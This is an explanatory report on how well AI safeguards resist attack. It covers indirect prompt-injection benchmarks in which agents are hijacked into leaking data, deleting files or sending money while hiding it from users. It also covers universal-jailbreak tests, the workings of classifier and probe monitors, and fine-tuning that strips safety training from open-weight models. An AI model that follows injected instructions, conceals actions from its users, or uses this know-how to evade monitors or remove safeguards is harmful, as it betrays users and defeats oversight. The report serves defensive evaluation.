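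The benchmark follows a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. For example, the agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One template, built on a claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

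For the new benchmark, participants looked for attacks in 28 fresh scenarios where the agent might leak private data, destroy files or send money. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. The table shows how often an attacker using these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
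| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. But the attackers did not adapt to the model under test. After the earlier competition, the organisers had also given developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models, so some developers may have trained on similar attacks.

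Anthropic therefore ran tests with stronger attackers as well. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario. These are the results with extended reasoning and no added safeguards:

| Model | Coding: attempts | Coding: scenarios | Computer use: attempts | Computer use: scenarios | Browser: attempts | Browser: scenarios |
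|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of 8 to 13. The coding figure may overstate Opus 5's resistance, because Shade had practised on earlier models, but in the computer-use test it practised directly on the test scenarios. Falls this large between versions would be unlikely if training had stopped helping. A review of the system card for two later models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement, so the trend seems to have continued.

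The progress is uneven, however. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the benchmark of collected attacks, but attacks in the browser succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5. A developer who had tested it only on coding would have had little warning of this. Refusals were uneven in the same way, as a model that was safe with text could fail with pictures.

Anthropic's products add classifiers that flag suspicious material before the model acts on it and block any dangerous actions that follow. With both protections in place, none of the 1,290 browser attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. This is a very good result, but the attempts covered 129 scenarios. If 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time.

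### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen separate chances

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of 15 independent attempts had a 0.031 probability of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%. The observed figure was 20.0%, so the attempts were not independent.

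The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 15.5% chance of success in a fifth of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 3.1%. After 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in 92% of the vulnerable ones, or about 18% of all scenarios, which is close to what Anthropic observed. Many of the successful attempts are in scenarios the attacker has already broken, so they don't increase the share of scenarios broken. Using similar attacks would have the same effect, because when one fails, its near-copies probably fail too.

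Successful attacks were also clustered in Anthropic's other tests. In the coding test, Shade broke 13 of the 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. At its 0.56% success rate, it would have broken about 27 if all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 came in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The overall rate of 0.54% therefore greatly understates the risk in that scenario and overstates it in most others.

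Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success, although by less than the formula implies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older benchmark of very strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 100 would have been 99%. According to VentureBeat, attackers of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

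### Attackers who can retry at scale

An attacker can put an injection on a public web page and wait for many agents to read it, instead of repeatedly targeting one person's agent. If each reading has on average a 0.2% chance of success, which is the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, a million readings would produce about 2,000 hijacked agents. This expected number is the same even if the attempts are not independent, but successes may then be clustered, so that one page hijacks almost no agents and another hijacks tens of thousands.

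The 0.2% comes from strong attacks written by people who could see the whole conversation. Most injections on real web pages are probably cruder, but a serious attacker would use their best attack, not an average one. At Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5%, the same million readings would produce 5,000 hijacked agents, so the newer model prevents three-fifths of those hijackings. This is a worthwhile improvement, and one would expect it if trained defences are catching up. But 2,000 failures may be as unacceptable as 5,000 to a developer deciding whether to let an agent that reads strangers' email also make payments.

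Retrying also risks detection, because failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Such monitoring could expose someone who makes 200 attempts on one company's agent. It would help less against a malicious web page that each agent reads only once, unless the developer can compare activity across all its users.

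## Expert tests of the safeguards on leading models

OpenAI already watches for accounts that keep asking for prohibited help, and this is one of several safeguards around its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four main layers around Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family:

1. Training teaches the model to refuse prohibited requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
2. Activation classifiers monitor the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it.
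3. A fast classifier looks for sensitive topics in every conversation. It passes what it finds to a slower model that OpenAI has trained to apply its rules, which blocks answers that break them.
4. If an account keeps making suspicious requests, OpenAI may review it, restrict it or ban it.

Training produces the first three layers. Account enforcement relies on trained monitors to detect suspicious activity, but the ban itself does not depend on training. A banned attacker can't use even a working jailbreak until they open another account.

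An extra layer of safeguards helps only if it stops attacks that the other layers miss. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. OpenAI therefore trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

OpenAI is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, because it expects serious harm to take many steps. A cyberattack might need hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new jailbreak for each would be slow and easy to notice. *Constitutional Classifiers* makes a similar argument about weapons. Its most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten prohibited questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting detailed help with each of ten steps, the chance of getting it for all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the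 steps are not independent, because whatever works on one will probably work on the rest.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than other leading developers have about theirs. The classifiers are based on a written description that Anthropic calls a constitution. Its section on chemical weapons prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

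A language model without safety training writes examples based on the constitution. To vary them, the developers translate them, reword them and insert them into known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of existing jailbreaks and have it invent new ones. The classifiers are Claude models trained on all of this data.

The classifier that checks answers has to judge them before they are finished, because users see the text as the model writes it. This makes training harder, because two answers may share a harmless opening but only one may become harmful. If the classifier learns from both in the ordinary way, it will give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, although nothing in it is harmful.

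*Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this problem in a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies the main model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds the results. A positive score z means that the probe considers the text harmful. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm, and then gives each position t in the text a weight:

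weight at t ∝ exp(z_t)

A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

The main model has to compute its internal numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. In one example, it needs about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The score that decides whether to block one of these exchanges is

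0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two make different mistakes.

### Fewer refusals and a lower running cost

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered.

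The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

To reduce refusals, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted subjects, diversified the training data and adjusted the alarm thresholds. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and blocked more of a sample of the testers' requests than the prototype had. This comparison somewhat favours the new version because the testers had not been trying to beat it. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

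In Anthropic's tests, the chemical-weapons version blocked about 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. Training classifiers on more kinds of disguise generally improved detection without raising the rate of false alarms. These results are close to what the lag explanation predicts for a held-out test. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and most disguised the kind of request that the classifiers had learned to recognise.

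Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless by itself. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. This raised the running cost by half, but later versions cost less to run than the original design. The table compares the four systems. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

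| System | Running cost (first system = 100) | Serious breaks | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in running cost is the clearest result. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were so few breaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. The last system is therefore probably more robust than the first, but this test can't show that it is more robust than the second or third. The bounty rules and some of the questions also changed between tests.

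No participant found a single attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. Outside experts using automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, but with substantial effort. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

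Bounty participants vary in skill and may give up when the prize no longer seems worth the effort. The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists who test models from different developers, often with inside information about the safeguards. Its December 2025 report covers two years of this work, during which the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

AISI measured how much expert time it took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the roughly 40-fold increase reflects the effort of finding them.

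However, biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found the same model's safeguards much easier to break in other subjects. Basic public jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Safeguards seem to be improving either quickly or hardly at all, depending on which models and subjects one compares. Progress was also more limited for models whose weights are public, since users can switch off the separate classifiers.

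AISI found evidence that more capable models are not much harder to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition worked on them. In a linear fit, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

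This seems to conflict with the finding by Howe and colleagues that larger models gained more from adversarial training. But Howe and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same kind of training, whereas AISI compared finished products from developers who had put very different amounts of effort into safeguards. Capability may make a model easier to protect without protecting it automatically. It can also help the attacker, who might communicate with a capable model in an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read. This is a practical example of the problem behind the proof about filters weaker than the model they guard.

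The low correlation is therefore evidence against waiting for more capable models to solve the problem, but not against training models better. If effort explains most of the differences between models, existing methods could probably improve many of the weaker ones.

### Tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute's published tests of OpenAI's models have since concentrated on cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that these included tasks the model carried out as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

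For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its own search first. It used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to look for universal jailbreaks automatically. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving software vulnerabilities:

| Conditions | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, initial safeguards | 10.0% |
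| Jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that this jailbreak hardly affected the model's abilities, so developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model less useful to an attacker. Two earlier attacks that Anthropic studied did reduce Claude Opus 4's score on a demanding science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

The last two rows show a successful patch. OpenAI does not report whether the patch also stopped reworked versions of the attack, but AISI's human testers provide some evidence. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and these too seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks it knew about, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

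The testers had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack. They could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that applied them, and each classifier's verdict as it came in. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had let the institute switch off some protections to test the others separately. An outsider would have to guess why an attempt had failed, and each failure could make a ban more likely. Nobody has published how much longer it would take to break the safeguards under those conditions.

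The test results also suggest which layers provided the protection. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol itself resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. On requests involving severe biological risk, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless biology requests the model answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. In effect, OpenAI accepted slightly less safety in the model's refusals to make it much more useful.

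The company added protection mainly around the model. It says the complete set of cyber safeguards around Sol blocks about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did. On a deliberately difficult test, its conversation monitor caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have caught, but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. Cyber misuse may be harder to block because defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help. A monitor strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many people trying to repair their own systems.

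### GPT-6 Astra and better refusal training

OpenAI focused again on the model's own refusals for its next major release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques but does not describe them.

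A gain of this size in one generation would be surprising if refusal training had reached a limit. But it is weaker evidence than a new round of expert attacks would be, because OpenAI does not say how closely the tests resemble the attacks used in training. The company also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, but this cannot measure how hard it would be to find new ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while also refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to accounts the company considers high-risk, so that it can refuse borderline requests from those accounts without refusing them from everyone. Even so, OpenAI expected Astra's cyber safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than the company would like.

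Astra is also more dangerous when misused. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A lower jailbreak rate may therefore not reduce expected harm, because each successful jailbreak gives the attacker a more capable tool.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

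Developers' tests use different questions and definitions of success, so their results are little help in judging which model has the strongest safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked leading models from four developers in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) divides known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest strengthen the attack, change the form of the text, or follow up on the model's first reply.

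The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team had a program choose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 based on what usually works, without tailoring them to any one model. The tests used 72 harmful requests for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The team screened the combinations in stages because running every combination on every request would have been too expensive. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 sampled requests on a subject, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it passed the last stage for at least one subject.

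| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly found more efficient ways to use the same weaknesses, since the expert's attacks did well on the same subjects as the random attacks. The true numbers may be higher, because the automated graders missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. The team did not test whether the answers were scientifically accurate.

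Biology was the exception again. None of the random combinations was a universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models, including the two that did badly on other subjects. The expert's combinations had produced ten for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. On the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Its developer evidently strengthened the safeguards for biology, but that protection did not extend to chemistry or explosives.

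One would expect this pattern if developers install defences one subject at a time. It counts against the idea that these models are as robust as present methods allow. It also shows that solving the problem for one subject may do little to solve it for another.

### How finding nothing becomes a dollar figure

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages, which the team calculated by dividing its total spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost someone to try combinations one at a time and stop at the first reliable one:

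cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The attacker saves money by screening combinations first. Confirming that one is reliable takes 103 attempts, but the first 8 are enough to discard most bad ones. If 10% pass the screening, for example, the average combination needs only 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts. The full calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten separate tricks. For the subjects in which random search had found a universal jailbreak, the estimated cost was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

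For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there were no successes to count, so the team could estimate only a minimum. Suppose a share p of all possible combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

(1 − p)^1000

If a fraction p of combinations work, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen ones all fail drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 3 in every 1,000 combinations work. An attacker choosing at random would then have to test at least 333 on average, which would cost at least about $14,200.

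That figure depends on how long the team searched as well as on the models. If the team had tried 10,000 combinations on the same models and still found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times as high. The figure is also identical for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biological requests on the two weaker models, so it can't show which of these is hardest to break.

More importantly, the minimum applies only to someone choosing at random from these building blocks. The team left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

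FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5, but the institute's experts broke the cyber safeguards of both within hours. If an expert's time cost $200 an hour, ten hours would cost $2,000, far below the leaderboard's minimum of $14,200. The experts had privileged access, which makes this comparison unfair to OpenAI, but the gap is large enough to show that the minimum is not the price of breaking the model. Nasr and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in published defences.

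### A minimum standard for developers

FAR.AI built its leaderboard to measure whether developers have installed known protections, and fixed attacks are a reasonable way to test this. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks should reliably get practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. A model that fails is missing defences that other developers already use, though one that passes may still be insecure.

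Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor a model's reasoning and internal activations as well as its inputs and outputs. An activation monitor may be harder to evade than a text filter because it uses the main model's internal representation of what it is writing. They also recommend testing combinations of jailbreaks and turning each discovery into a template for later tests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence exists. This is persuasive for the two weaker models. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year improving their layered defences by the time of the test, and their models resisted all 1,500 combinations. The difference between $58 and $14,200 comes mostly from a lag in deployment, which the other developers could reduce without new research.

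The argument does not apply to the two stronger models, because FAR.AI found no weaknesses in them to classify. They still fail when skilled people adapt to the defence, and the leaderboard does not measure whether a known remedy would stop those people.

### Whether breaking the best safeguards is getting harder

If safeguards are catching up, the effort needed to find a new break should keep rising. The published times for universal jailbreaks give only a rough picture:

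| Safeguards tested | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in AISI's comparison | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later model in AISI's comparison | Biology | over 7 hours |
| Anthropic's separate classifiers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 27 hours on average |
| Anthropic's classifier for prompt and answer together | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 100 hours |
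| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | often within hours |

The figures for Anthropic's classifiers are the hours that participants in the bounty programme reported spending on four successful attacks on the first system and one on the second. The institute's testers are more specialised and had better access, so they get more done in an hour.

In each of the first two pairs, the newer safeguard took longer to break. The rise from minutes to hours is too large to be measurement error, and it happened after developers added new layers. This is good evidence that at least some of the earlier weakness came from defences lagging behind new failures. The cyber results show no similar rise between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's additional classifiers and very large automated search.

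A steady time of several hours could mean that the defences have stopped improving, or that the attackers are improving just as fast as the defences. OpenAI says that many of its outside testers have worked on several launches and build up their techniques from one to the next. The institute has had the same opportunity, and its testers had more information about GPT-5.6's safeguards than ordinary attackers would. A fair comparison would have the same people attack the old and new safeguards in the same period, with the same access. Without one, we can't tell from the cyber times whether OpenAI's safeguards became stronger.

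The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which is somewhat better evidence for a structural limit. If patches also protected against related attacks, each round should leave fewer of them to find, but the testers kept finding them within hours. However, the testing and patching took place over a short period before a single launch, which may have been long enough to patch individual attacks but not to retrain the model. Astra's refusal rate suggests that retraining can make a large difference. An expert test of Astra comparable to those of GPT-5.6 would show how much of that gain remains when attackers adapt their methods.

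Safeguards can be worth having even if experts always break them eventually. AISI points out that a capability usually becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so developers can't keep it from everyone indefinitely. But strong safeguards on the best models can delay when attackers get easy access to it. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the same models during that time to find and repair flaws.

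## Safety training in models whose weights are public

The protections around GPT-5.6 Sol work only because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it privately. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, the developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it or what goes in and out. If the download includes a separate classifier, the user can delete it, and there is no account to ban. The developer also can't patch copies that people already have, so a defence that is behind the attacks when the weights come out stays behind in those copies.

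When a model's weights are public, the only safeguards that remain are those inside the weights, and users can change the weights too. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies fine-tune models to suit their own work, but someone can just as easily fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a few examples written for the purpose were enough to undermine a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning with no harmful intent could also weaken it.

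One explanation for why fine-tuning can undo safety training is that the model's abilities are still in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says safety training often acts like a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Fine-tuning then only has to remove the wrapper. This fits the finding that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

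### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, applies the idea that Mądry and colleagues used on images, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. They began with Meta's Llama 3 8B and scrambled its internal representation of a dangerous subject. They then ran 750 rounds of the following:

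1. The training program simulates several attacks, each of which fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text.
2. It measures how confidently each attacked model predicts text about the dangerous subject.
3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attacks would leave the model less confident. The same adjustment also rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well.

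In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

λ × E[ L_danger(attack(θ)) ] + L_ordinary(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks. L_danger is large when the attacked model is confident about dangerous text, and L_ordinary is large when the model handles ordinary text badly. The number λ sets the balance between these two terms, and was 3 or 4 for dangerous knowledge.

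The team tested the result with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. After fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, a model protected by an earlier method scored 64.9% on average, while the TAR model scored 35.2%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals than at blocking dangerous knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

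Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then re-examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The group included Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who later worked on the retest of twelve published defences. The group ran three of the original attacks, two of which had reportedly failed completely, five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed. For all three, the best run raised the biology score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

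Qi and colleagues also found why the original attacks had often failed. TAR made the first few updates so large that they could wreck the model, but it did little to stop an attack that avoided this early damage. In an early version of TAR, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format raised its score from about 25% to above 45% without any fine-tuning, so much of the knowledge was still there. A corrected version did not have this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its score on a set of mathematics problems was 4.8%, down from 74.4% before TAR.

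An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current one claims hundreds. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varied with the type of fine-tuning, and they think targeted training could fix these gaps. They may be right, since the simulated attacks were short and covered a narrow range. But an attacker with the weights can keep trying new settings in private, and the developer gets no chance to respond.

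Later work suggests that other defences share these problems with TAR. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past similar defences without fine-tuning, raising attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They point out that the defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful, but the model has usually learned it already in pretraining. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, describes a "crisis" in the field because researchers use such different attacks and measures.

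### Removing dangerous material before training

If dangerous knowledge survives attempts to suppress it, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would take too much computing power, so the researchers filtered the documents in two stages. A simple program first searched for terms from a list compiled by a language model. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checked the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version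 skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining data.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Methods applied after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences in the retest. Wikipedia text should not teach a model much about biological weapons, so fine-tuning on it helps show whether an ability is absent or only suppressed.

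O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no loss of unrelated ability on standard tests, whereas TAR had badly damaged the model it was applied to. But the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the models were weaker than other open models of their size. We don't know whether filtering would do more damage to a model that has to carry out long scientific tasks.

The main weakness of filtering appeared when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract, because filtering had not affected their ability to understand and reason about a text. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

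The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. But a capable model might explain the document, combine it with others and correct the user's mistakes, so filtering probably protects less as models get better at using what they read. A company that runs a filtered model itself could benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

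### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Resisting ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement over resisting a few hundred, but an attack of that length is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

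O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run several thousand more, but they expect finding good text to train on to be the greater obstacle. Creating WMDP and its associated training text cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material should be harder to collect than a research substitute. This argument is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but less reassuring when the material is already public and the filter has only kept it out of one model.

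Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is mostly public. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chat models learn from text. They pretrained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, but changed little for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability for at most about $80.

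Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for a model about a fifth as large. If the computation needed keeps rising with model size, removing the safeguard from a much larger model could become expensive. But even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only about $8,000, which would stop some individuals but few organisations.

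*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to make relearning harder by combining filtering with suppression during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text that a classifier rated most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text each model then had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

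| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then suppression after pretraining | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
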